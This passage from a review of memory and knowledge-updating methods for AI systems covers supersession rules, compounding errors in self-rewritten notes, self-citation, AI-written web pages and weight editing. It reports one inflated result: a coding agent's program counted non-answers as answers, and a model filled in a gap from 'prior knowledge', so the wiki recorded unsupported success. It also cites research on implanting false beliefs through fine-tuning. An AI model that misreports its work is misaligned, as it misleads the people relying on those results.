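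These results come from the product's maker, who tested a single 7-billion-parameter model on sentences written from templates. Yadav says that RAG "by construction" cannot avoid serving outdated facts. That holds for these tests because nothing in the text showed which version was newer, but Murshed's models mostly avoided the error once they could see the dates. MemStrata also did worse on ordinary prose. In a messier test, its extractor produced usable subjects and relations for only about 44% of the facts, and MemStrata scored 62%, compared with 74% for a RAG system with an extra ranking step. Yadav considered that test a flawed measure of supersession and reported it in an appendix instead of the main results. A system that reads FDA notices and news articles would face prose much more like the messy test than the templates.

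### Recognising the same fact

A supersession rule depends on its key, the label the system uses to recognize that two statements are about the same fact. MemStrata's key combines the subject and relation. If the key is too specific, the system misses real updates. Murshed showed this by shortening names in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". A system that matched full names exactly put the current fact first 97.2% of the time before the change and 16.9% after it.

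Matching names by shared three-letter sequences recovered most of the loss, bringing the score to 71.4%. Also applying this matching to the user's question raised it to 83.1%. But matching by spelling won't connect citalopram to its brand name, Celexa, so the medicines assistant would also need a list of alternative names.

If the key used to match facts is too broad, new facts remove unrelated ones. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports that matching memories only by their storage address wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection about a single subject. The system did better when a language model also judged whether the two statements conflicted. With that check, one version running on Qwen3 8B reached 83% accuracy on revised facts, compared with 34% when new facts did not replace old ones.

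### Counting support and contradiction

MemStrata replaces an entry as soon as one later statement disagrees with it. TEPA, a memory system from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, waits for more evidence. Each memory has a key and a value, along with two counts. The support count *s* goes up when new evidence under the same key agrees with the value, and the conflict count *f* goes up when it disagrees. TEPA then estimates the probability that the memory is still valid:

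*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a memory with no evidence a score of one half. TEPA revokes a memory if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the memory's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. A revoked memory no longer appears in searches but stays in an archive.

The first rule can be very slow. Suppose the assistant has checked the 60 mg limit ten times against the old label, so *s* = 10 and *f* = 0. After the label changes, each check counts as a contradiction. After 24 contradictions, *q* is 11/36, or 0.306, and the assistant still keeps the memory. The 25th lowers *q* to 11/37, or 0.297, which is finally low enough to remove it. If the assistant checks the label once a month, it would keep giving the old limit for about two years. A fact with more confirmations would last even longer, although its past accuracy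 has no bearing on whether the label has changed.

Fast adaptation therefore depends on the rule about recent outcomes. Zhou and colleagues don't include the number of outcomes it covers, or its window, in their list of default settings, but they found that a longer window slowed adaptation. With a window of three, the assistant would drop the old limit after two contradictory monthly checks instead of 25, because a success rate of one in three is just below the 0.34 threshold. With a window of five, it would take four checks.

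A short window makes it just as easy to remove a true fact. With a window of three, two false reports in a row would remove the correct 40 mg limit, even if a hundred earlier checks had confirmed it. TEPA proposes a replacement after three pieces of evidence agree on it. A new value with three supports and no conflicts scores 0.8, above the 0.6 it needs to become active, so a third copy of the same false report could replace the correct limit with the false one. A fuller version of TEPA first tests new memories on sample tasks. The counts also treat all evidence alike, so a contradiction from a blog post counts as much as the FDA's notice.

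### When memory is worse than none

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks. Each of the 50 runs had 160 tasks in four phases. In the reversal phase, the right tool changed without warning. The researchers compared TEPA against an agent with no memory and an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every stored item in use.

During the reversal, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with append-only memory, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with TEPA. Append-only memory did worse than no memory because old memories led the agent to the wrong tool, while without them it sometimes picked the right one. A version of the test with real data files gave nearly the same results (20.3%, 29.8% and 95.0%). Without revocation, TEPA's success rate fell to 21.1%.

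A simple "last write wins" rule, which keeps only the newest value for each key, also scored 21.0%. It scored this low because the researchers had it save only successful experiences, so an agent that kept following its old memory and failing had nothing new to save. On a separate test that stated each new fact directly, last write wins and TEPA both scored 89.0%, and append-only memory scored 58.3%. TEPA's counting therefore helps when an agent has to infer a change from its own failures. When a new fact is stated directly, as with a published dose limit, simple replacement may do just as well.

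Let ξ be the probability that a search returns an outdated value, and η the probability that the agent then follows it. According to Zhou and colleagues, append-only memory does worse than no memory when ξη is greater than the benefit the agent gets from memories that are still correct. An agent that does fairly well without memory gains less from correct memories and loses more by following outdated ones. In a test of changing user preferences, the agent succeeded 83.7% of the time during the reversal with no memory and 13.8% with append-only memory. Over the whole test, even the fuller version of TEPA did no better than no memory, within the margin of error.

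The simulated agents were fixed programs, not language models, and they received perfectly accurate keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. On the longest history in the direct-statement test, TEPA answered none of the questions, while append-only memory answered 35%.

### Updating the facts that depend on a change

One change often makes several other entries wrong. If Bob leaves his company for Google, the entry for his employer needs to change, and so does an entry that lists Jane as his coworker. A rule that matches subjects and relations will update Bob's employer but not the coworker entry, because the new statement doesn't mention Jane.

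*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ERASE, a method that tries to catch these effects when a document arrives. ERASE first retrieves the stored facts that most resemble the document. A language model then decides whether the document supports each fact, contradicts it or leaves it unaffected. If the document contradicts a fact, the model marks the fact as false or rewrites it to make it true. For example, if the store contains "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and a document reports that UPS has fired Mary, the model can change the entry to "Bob works at UPS". Finally, ERASE adds the new facts from the document. Each entry keeps a dated history of when it was true or false.

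ERASE was more accurate than RAG on questions about news and about conversations that stated every change outright, by 7 to 13 percentage points with the Mixtral 8x7B model and 6 to 10 points with Llama 3 8B. It did slightly worse on facts that had never changed. With Mixtral, for example, its accuracy on unchanged facts in those conversations was 82%, compared with 86% for RAG. Li and colleagues attribute most of that loss to breaking the text into separate facts, which can introduce small errors.

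ERASE did much worse when the system had to work out the consequences of a change. In these conversations, on questions about facts that had changed once, Mixtral answered 20.1% correctly with ERASE and 20.9% with RAG. Llama 3 scored 26.5% with ERASE and 26.4% with an unedited store of extracted facts. The search often missed the dependent entries, since an entry about Jane may not look much like a message about Bob's new job. Even when it found them, the models struggled to work out what had changed.

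Both models were small by current standards, but newer work suggests that the problem remains. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 expert-checked scenarios, found that changes with knock-on effects were especially hard for AI agents. For example, the assistant's table of maximum doses could keep the old citalopram limit after the main entry changes. *STALE* also found that a model could identify a memory as out of date and then fail to act on the newer information.

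Letting a model edit nearby entries also puts correct ones at risk. Murshed rebuilt ERASE and tested it on 150 Wikidata facts. With GLM-4.6 making the edits, the current version ranked first in the search results 95.3% of the time, the best result among the four memory systems compared. With the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 85.3%, and for 13.3% of the facts the search results no longer contained any version. The model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

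Graphiti, another system in the comparison, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use those marks. The search put the current fact first 34.7% of the time by default and 83.3% of the time after Murshed changed it to prefer valid entries.

### A permanent allergy and a passing cold

Supersession can also erase a true fact even when the system applies its rules correctly. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, generated life histories for fictional users and had a language model turn them into chats and emails. Since the histories came first, Spencer knew what was true on each date and could check what different memory systems had kept. One user had a permanent allergy, which a memory system filed under the user's current state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the system filed it in the same place, replacing the allergy.

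The error came from storing the two compatible facts under a key that could hold only one value. Spencer also checked whether the system could tell permanent facts from temporary ones on a five-level scale. It chose the expected level for 120 of 161 facts, or 75%. An owner who wanted to lock the permanent facts, as the last section suggested, couldn't rely on this kind of automatic sorting to find them all.

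Many facts can have several values at once. A patient may take four drugs, and a politician may hold two offices. When Murshed included such facts, a system with one slot per fact kept 89% of the values that were true at the same time. A system that stored everything and gave more weight to recent entries kept 94%.

Spencer's study also bears on how to store old values. One memory system wrote the earlier value into the text of the new entry, such as "the limit is 40 mg; before August 2011 it was 60 mg". It answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly. Another kept the versions as separate linked records and answered 72 correctly. Spencer attributes the difference to the separate records, which presented outdated values to the model as if they were independent facts. The difference is only seven answers, though, and the two systems also differed in other ways.

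The best memory system depended on the length of the history. After three weeks, a summary with a fixed size limit answered 81.2% of questions correctly, and a graph that kept everything answered 75.9%. After nine weeks, the summary scored 78.4% and the graph 90.4%, because the summary had dropped older material to make room. *Supersede* (2026) likewise found that agents with limited memory got worse at tracking changes as conversations grew, and that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap.

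All of Spencer's memory systems did far better than the system with no memory, which was correct about 16% of the time. Nobody can guess a fictional person's employer, so even an imperfect memory helped, whereas TEPA's simulated agent could sometimes pick the right tool by luck. Spencer's comparison is limited because the users were synthetic, one model wrote all the answers, and Spencer publishes a memory library based on the best-performing design.

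### What a newest-wins rule can't decide

Keeping the newest value means assuming that the world has changed and that the latest report describes it correctly. *MemConflict* (2026), a test of long-term memory, separates true updates from two other kinds of conflict: claims that are incompatible, and values that are each correct under different conditions.

The 40 mg and 20 mg limits for citalopram are both correct, but for different patients. If the extractor assigns both limits the subject "maximum daily dose of citalopram", the one it reads second will replace the first. If the 20 mg limit remains, some younger patients may get too little of the drug. If the 40 mg limit remains, the assistant may recommend twice the permitted dose to a 72-year-old.

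Rules that differ by jurisdiction cause the same problem. The EU and the US set different limits for lead in workers' blood, so an entry that doesn't name the jurisdiction could switch back and forth as the system reads EU and US pages. The system can avoid this by including the patient group or jurisdiction in the entry's key, but it has to detect that the condition matters.

In a real dispute, the date of a report is weak evidence of who is right. Suppose two studies disagree about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. A system that always prefers the newest source would present the later study's conclusion as settled, then reverse its answer if a third study sided with the first. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a memory that weighs the strength of the evidence as well as its date. It keeps the losing claim, labelled "contested" or "superseded", so a doctor could see that the question is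 open.

Leaving some conflicts undecided also reduces errors. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a program that resolves conflicts by fixed rules and preserves disputed information. The program made 67.8% fewer incorrect overwrites than the "last write wins" rule on one test and 45.3% fewer on another. It also settled fewer conflicts, so a person or another system would have to resolve the rest.

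Later reports can also be wrong. If the assistant reread the notice and misread the FDA's table, the false 60 mg entry would be newer than the correct one. MemStrata's rule would then close the correct entry and link it to the false one. The ledger keeps the correct entry, so somebody could restore it, but until then the assistant would give the wrong limit.

Old information under a new date is harder to catch. A correctly dated blog post from December 2011, after the FDA's notice, might repeat the 60 mg limit from the previous label. A ledger with two time axes helps only if the system works out that the post describes the rules before August, which the post may not mention. MemStrata would restore the old limit after reading one such post. TEPA, with a window of three, would drop the correct limit after two and could adopt the old one after a third. Neither system's rule takes into account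 that the FDA, not the blog, sets the limit.

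## How errors build up when a system rewrites its own notes

If the medicines assistant stores one wrong dose and only repeats it to doctors, the error affects only those answers. Many systems also write new entries from existing ones, so one mistake can produce others. This can happen without an attacker, and even when every outside source is correct.

### A system that learned from its own facts

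Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem long before large language models. In January 2010 they started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program meant to read the web continuously and indefinitely. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

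NELL used the facts it had collected to find text patterns, then used those patterns to find more facts. For example, it looked for phrases that often surrounded the names of cities already in its knowledge base and found "mayor of X". It then used that phrase to find new cities, added them to its knowledge base, and searched for more phrases with the longer list. Other components read lists and tables on web pages or classified names by their spelling.

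A mistake could spread through the same loop. NELL had correctly filed "cookies" under baked goods. From sentences about web browsers, it then learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which brought in "persistent cookies" as a candidate. The spelling component gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good. It later put computer files in the same category.

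Carlson and colleagues sampled 100 beliefs from each third of the run and judged 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Overall, an estimated 74% of the 242,453 beliefs were correct. With samples of 100, the figure for each third could be off by up to about ten points, far too little to explain the fall. The judges also accepted facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach, so the errors were not just outdated facts.

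Carlson and colleagues say the decline happened because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led to more mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Accuracy also varied widely between categories. All 75 record labels they sampled were correct, but accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero over successive thirds of the run. Spam from online casinos had filled that category with strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and NELL added 2,472 more entries to it in the last third.

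NELL's main protection was a set of coupling constraints, rules linking what it learned in one category to what it learned in others. Some categories excluded each other, so NELL would not accept a known city as a scientist. Each relation also accepted only certain kinds of things. NELL probably failed to reject "persistent cookies" because it hadn't put the term in any other category, so there was no conflict to detect.

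NELL also required strong evidence before it accepted a candidate: either one component had to be more than 90% confident, or several had to propose the same thing. For text patterns, the confidence was 1 − 0.5^*c*, where *c* is the number of accepted patterns that found the candidate, so four patterns were enough (0.94). The formula treats each pattern as independent evidence, but patterns learned from the same mistaken belief are likely to be wrong together.

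During this run, somebody spent a few minutes after every ten iterations reviewing the inference rules NELL had proposed, and approved 92% of them. One of the rejected rules would have classified any media-sector blog as a New York newspaper. Nobody corrected the facts, and NELL could not withdraw a belief once it had accepted it. Carlson and colleagues proposed that people help for 10 to 15 minutes a day, partly by reviewing patterns. Rejecting a pattern such as "X are enabled in" takes seconds and blocks everything NELL would have added from it.

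In October 2010 the journalist Steve Lohr reported that NELL had learned 390,000 facts, with an estimated accuracy of 87%. By then the team was correcting obvious errors every few weeks. These corrections probably explain part of the improvement from the earlier estimate of 74%, though the two estimates may be based on different methods.

### One fact in a write-back wiki

Today's write-back systems use a language model in place of NELL's patterns, but they also build new entries on old ones. Wen and Ku tested a small wiki system that began with a manual about the software OpenClaw and wrote a page about its developer, Peter Steinberger. Their third question needed more than the wiki contained, so the system searched the web and found new facts, including that Steinberger had joined OpenAI. A model merged these facts into his page in date order, overwriting the old version. The fourth question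 was what he had been doing before he joined OpenAI. The system answered from that page alone.

Here the write-back worked as intended. If the search result had read "Steinberger is in talks to join OpenAI" and the merge had dropped "in talks", the move would have appeared as a fact on the page and then in the fourth answer.

The system's instructions make such an error hard to correct. The system must answer a repeated question from the wiki, and it can't search the web until the model in charge of the wiki has reported that the answer isn't there. A wrong answer is therefore worse than a missing one, because it prevents a search that might correct it.

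Overwriting also prevents anyone from later comparing the merged sentence with its source, unless the system saves the web page it found. The model itself selects what to keep. Wen and Ku quote a log in which it rated one of its own conclusions "importance level 3" and wrote a new page for it, although nobody had explicitly programmed that step.

### Summaries of summaries

Even a very careful model will lose facts if it keeps rewriting its own text. Suppose each rewrite of a page corrupts any given fact with probability *p*, and later rewrites never repair it. The share of facts that survive *n* rewrites is

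(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5%, about 61% of the facts survive 100 rewrites, and half are gone after 138. To keep 95% of them through 100 rewrites, the error rate would have to be about 0.05%, ten times lower.

If the system writes each new version from the original source instead, it doesn't inherit errors from the previous version, so the risk that any given fact is corrupted stays near 0.5% however many versions there have been. As a compromise, the system could go back to the source at every twentieth rewrite. The share of corrupted facts would then climb from 0.5% to about 9.5% before each return to the source, and fall back to 0.5% after it.

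The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the number of rewrites varies widely between pages. If each new source changes 12 pages of a 709-page wiki, like the one described earlier, an average page is rewritten once every 59 sources and needs nearly 6,000 sources to reach 100 rewrites. But the assistant's table of maximum doses might change with every notice about a dose and reach 100 rewrites within a year or two. The pages that tie many subjects together are rewritten most, and doctors probably consult them most as well.

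Real errors also affect some facts more than others. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on tests of overall recall. An owner who checked only the average score could miss the loss.

### What repeated rewriting did to agents' notes

The most detailed measurements come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In consolidation, an agent condenses the records of its past tasks into general lessons and revises those lessons as new records arrive.

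The researchers' clearest test used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without notes. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions to those puzzles and had it update its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so the piecemeal updating must have caused the decline.

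Because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model had already solved, some decline on a second attempt was likely anyway. A larger version of the test, with 33 puzzles and ten complete runs, gives a fairer baseline. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Without notes, the model solved every puzzle at least once in the ten runs. After one pass it never solved 11 of them, and after ten passes it never solved 13.

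Notes often helped at first. Zhang and colleagues also let four models freely inspect, revise or delete their own notes.

| Model | No notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of the later fall is chance, because the best score is the highest of several readings. Still, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished ten points below their scores without notes, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its own. GPT-5.5 was by far the strongest model on these puzzles and gained almost nothing from notes even at its best.

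Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) changed accuracy by less than four points, so the prompt's length doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. Automatically improving the instructions recovered some of that loss, but it did so by telling the model to treat its notes as unreliable.

To find out which part of the update caused the harm, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied what it could do to its notes.

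| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing only the model's ability to rewrite notes raised accuracy by 20.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20.0 points. They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the difference is small. The model seems to have copied faults from its old notes into new ones even when it left the old ones unchanged. Deleting notes helped, probably because it removed some of the bad ones.

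These notes were advice on solving puzzles, and a strategy is much harder to copy correctly than a fact such as a dose limit. A wiki that contains mostly facts may therefore accumulate errors more slowly, but it will also contain judgements and conditions, which are harder to keep accurate in a rewrite.

### Lost conditions

Many of the faulty lessons no longer included the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, lessons from one type of task misled the agent on another type that differed by a single step, such as cleaning an object before putting it away. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one note encouraged the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that note raised the success rate.

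Zhang and colleagues compared notes written separately for each task with notes that combined all the tasks so far, using a sequence of 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab. The combined notes gathered overgeneralised entries about five times as fast, based on a language model's labels, and the gap grew with every task.

A medical wiki could lose important exceptions when a model rewrites it. If the model condenses twenty drug pages into one table with room for only one number per drug, it could easily omit citalopram's lower maximum dose for older patients.

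### Guesses filed as findings

An entry can also be wrong from the start because the system recorded something it had never established. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a project in which two researchers' coding agents wrote the shared wiki. The project's aim was to build a program that would read manufacturers' websites and answer the same 20 questions about each company. According to the wiki, the program had answered all 20 for two manufacturers. The result for the second manufacturer mattered more because it was the evidence that the same questions worked for different companies.

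While testing a later version, one of the researchers noticed an answer that gave its source as "Prior knowledge". The model had not found the answer on the website and had filled it in from its training. This made the researcher doubt the earlier results and recheck them, which showed that the program had been counting any reply as an answer, including "not visible on this page".

The wiki had kept the replies to every question, so the researcher could recount without rerunning anything. Only 14 answers for the first manufacturer and 12 for the second had evidence behind them. After correcting the count, the researcher ran both experiments again and got 18 out of 20 each time. The new totals were higher than the recount partly because the inflated figures had made the work look nearly finished, so the program had stopped exploring too early. On one site, the program now extracted 54 concepts,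 up from 16.

Of the 40 recorded answers, 14 had no evidence, and the wiki worded them no differently from the other 26. A person found them with the help of an odd source label and detailed records. If the agents had kept only the summary "20 of 20", nobody could have recounted the answers.

Saboia Moreira and Sweet left the original claims in the wiki beside the corrections so that later readers could learn from the mistake. This helps people, but models often answer from an outdated version when both are in their context. The developers of the wiki template reported the case, and the project's records are private. This single case shows that this kind of error happens, but not how often.

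### When a system cites itself

Suppose the assistant has a false 60 mg entry and uses it to write a summary page on antidepressants. A later search returns both pages, which agree only because one was copied from the other. A memory such as TEPA, which counts supporting evidence, could treat the summary as new confirmation. NELL's formula gives 94% confidence to a claim with four independent pieces of support, but if all four come from one source, the confidence should be only 50%, the same as for a single piece.

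Models also seem to favour their own text. For *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected 1,019 questions, most of them comparisons such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", along with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for them. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, added the article to the sources without indicating that the model had written it, and asked the question again.

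When one of its own articles was among the sources, GPT-5.2 Chat cited it 38.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% for human-written pages and 9.4% for other AI-written pages. Part of the reason is that the model's own articles answered the question more directly. When Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed to 38.2% against 13.3%. They can't tell whether the model's preference is for its own style or its own opinions.

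As Druck and Smith repeated the cycle, the answers became more alike. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, all ten answers ended up naming the same items or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, paraphrasing each other. They call this collapse. When they replaced a single source with a self-written article, 22.8% of the list questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when they replaced every source. Without any self-written articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

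The content of the answers changed too. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten original lists of the best video games of all time but in none of the final ones, even though no new information about the game had come in.

Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, so their results measure lost variety, not an error rate. The results still show that a model's repeated agreement with itself is poor evidence that a stored claim is true. Their simulations also never added new outside material, whereas people keep publishing on the web. A private wiki that answers from its own pages and saves the answers is much closer to the simulations.

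### AI-written pages in search results

A system that stores nothing can still retrieve AI-written text when it searches the web. Druck and Smith used GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, to check the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. It labelled 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes. Most of the questions were also product comparisons, which had the highest share of pages labelled this way. Both researchers work at Graphite, which makes a tool for tracking prompts. They couldn't tell which pages came from the same model that later cited them, so the figures don't show that collapse is already happening on the web.

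Ordinary accuracy tests may show no problem if AI-written pages are good. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small model, combine those results into new articles in the style of a site trying to rank highly in search, and added up to 20 of these articles per question.

When AI-written articles made up 67% of the collection, they took about 80% of the top ten places and made up 82% to 87% of the sources cited in the answers. Yet accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% when a keyword method ranked the pages and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did. The model that judged the articles rated 67% of the AI-written ones correct, compared with 52% of the originals.

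For someone with a single question, those articles were as good as the originals or better. But all 20 came from the same ten pages, so they weren't independent, and any error that made it into several of them would look like wide agreement. Yu and colleagues describe the result as "deceptively healthy". Corrections would also spread slowly. If the FDA changed a dose limit and the original pages were updated, the 20 articles would keep the old figure until somebody regenerated them.

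### When accumulated notes help

Whether keeping notes saves money depends on the alternative. Wen and Ku's wiki used about 47,000 tokens to answer four questions. Giving the model the whole manual every time would have taken about 305,000, but they estimate that plain RAG would have needed only about 13,600.

| Method | Tokens over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 1.0 million |
| Wiki, questions on a few topics | 3.9 million |
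| Wiki, questions on many topics | 15.6 million |
| Whole document every time | 21.0 million |

The wiki does best when people keep returning to the same subjects, as a researcher or programmer might. Someone who asks about a new subject each day pays for notes that are never used again. Even in the best case, the wiki never became cheaper than plain RAG.

Wen and Ku argue that the extra tokens create a lasting asset, which gains value as the system refines its entries. Zhang and colleagues' results count against the idea that refining adds value, since it was one of the most harmful steps. Wen and Ku's cost model also has no term for errors. It assumes that questions take fewer tokens to answer as the wiki covers more of them, so a false entry would reduce the tokens needed for the next question as much as a true one.

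The evidence that memory improves results is stronger, but much of the benefit comes from keeping the original records. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded on 54% of tasks with no memory and 90% with complete records of earlier tasks. Three methods that condensed the same kind of experience into notes scored between 58% and 79%. Condensed notes scored higher than records in some tests. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one kind of notes, compared with 70% for the best selection of records and 68% with no memory.

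In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model's notes held up better when it wrote them in one pass over all the material and kept different kinds of task separate. Agents that could choose whether to condense their records mostly kept them raw and wrote few general lessons. They usually did better than agents that had to condense at every step. When the researchers removed the raw records and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to about what it had been with no memory.

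Raw records can't pile up forever, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to condense them. For a wiki, the safest way is to keep every source and occasionally rebuild the pages from them. With thousands of sources, each rebuild takes a lot of computation, because the model has to do much of the rereading that the wiki was meant to avoid.

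## Writing new facts into a model's weights

An external store leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even when the model is given the 40 mg entry, it may still answer with the 60 mg limit it learned in training. A system could instead change the weights so that the model gives the new limit without looking anything up. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples.

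### How ALAS retrains a model

Atreja (2025), in *ALAS*, describes a system that does this with very little human involvement. Somebody names a subject, such as recent versions of the programming language Python, and can set a budget. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. A language model with web access plans a list of topics, leaving out those that earlier rounds covered well.
2. For each topic, it searches the web and writes questions and answers with citations. Its instructions ask for several independent sources and favour official documentation. The first Python round had 10 topics with 10 questions each.
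3. The system fine-tunes the target model on this material, going through it one to three times.
4. It tests the new model, and a language model acting as judge grades the answers against reference answers.
5. For each wrong answer, a second kind of training (direct preference optimisation) makes the reference answer more likely and the model's own answer less likely.
6. The system tests the model again and plans the next round around its weak topics. It stops when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out.

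On 50 Python questions, accuracy rose from about 15% to 90% after two rounds. On 40 questions about newly disclosed security flaws, it rose from 10% or less to about 85% after one round. Atreja had no answer key for the questions about trends in academic research and reports only that 8 of 10 answers became specific. Fine-tuning a large model cost tens of dollars per run.

These results call for some caution. The starting score of 15% is surprisingly low, since Python 3.12 came out in October 2023 and GPT-4.1, Atreja's example of a target model, dates from April 2025. The text describes test questions that differ from the training questions, but the pseudocode tests the model on its training data, which would mostly measure memorisation. The paper also reads like a draft, and one sentence still gives the improvement as "XX% → YY%". Atreja argues that RAG is slower and needs outside access,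 but gives no accuracy figures for comparison.

### Who checks the training data

In ALAS, nobody has to approve the answers before the model trains on them. Software checks their format, removes near-duplicates and personal data, and drops citations to blocked websites. A human reviewer later looks at 5% of the judge's grades, mainly to improve the judge.

If the system misreads the FDA's notice and writes 60 mg as the reference answer for citalopram, fine-tuning teaches the model to answer 60 mg, and the judge marks that correct. If the model still answers 40 mg, step 5 trains it not to. ALAS keeps its previous model unless the new one does better on test questions, but that test won't detect the mistake if its reference answers came from the same misreading.

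Training doesn't filter out falsehoods by itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on invented documents or conversations can implant false facts, including bad baking advice.

### Models that write their own study material

A model learns little from training on a document once. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on short passages, then tested it on questions about them without showing it the text. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Accuracy reached 39.7% when the model also trained on implications it had drawn from the passages. After the researchers rewarded it for writing implications that led to better scores, accuracy rose to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

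The same model could use these passages when they were in its prompt, so retrieving the right passage from a store would probably have worked much better than 47%. The reward also depends on questions with known answers, and a new FDA notice doesn't come with those. When passages arrived one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a hand check of 150 sentences from EntiGraph, a method that has a model write study material about the people and things in a source. About half the sentences were matters of opinion, and almost all the rest were correct. But the sources were simple articles, and the paper warns that a model might invent more facts when writing about a complex research paper. *It's All Training* (2026) argues that because EntiGraph has no step that enforces agreement with the source, the writing model's errors pass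 to the model that studies the text.

A model can even learn falsehoods that it has already rejected. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions, using a common method that rewards all of a model's reasoning if the final answer is right. A model might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and still earn the reward for naming Everest as the highest mountain. Depending on the model and the questions, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement. After training, the models were 4.83 percentage points more likely to pick those falsehoods in a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.17 points for similar falsehoods that had earned no reward. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the falsehood.

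The average rise of five points is modest, and picking an option is different from stating a falsehood unprompted. ALAS also avoids this problem because it trains on finished answers. A system that trained on its own research notes, including the dead ends, might still have it.

### Editing a single fact

Direct editing tries to change one fact without any general retraining. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the main approach. Certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table. When the model reads "citalopram", one part of the layer produces a vector *k*, the key, and a matrix of weights *W*₀ turns it into another vector *v*, the value, which steers the model towards "60 mg". The editor works out the value that would produce "40 mg", then looks for a small change Δ to the matrix that minimises

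λ₁‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + λ₂‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, whose keys and values make up *K*₁ and *V*₁. The second measures the disturbance to existing knowledge, represented by *K*₀ and *V*₀. The two λs weight these terms. Every fact goes through the same matrix, so editing one can disturb the others.

Early tests made writing new facts into a model's weights look nearly solved, with success rates around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success came from how the tests were run. Researchers had fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Asked a question about April Fools' Day, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the correct answer was "April 1st". The old tests would have ignored everything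 after the date. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 7B answer normally, single edits by six methods worked 38.5% of the time on average.

### Hundreds and thousands of edits

A self-updating system would make edits continually, and the older methods fail badly at this. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the average success rate across three models was about 9%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, but the models kept only 0.4% to 20.4% of their unrelated answers. Another method, GRACE, which kept its edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer but got about 2% of the new facts right.

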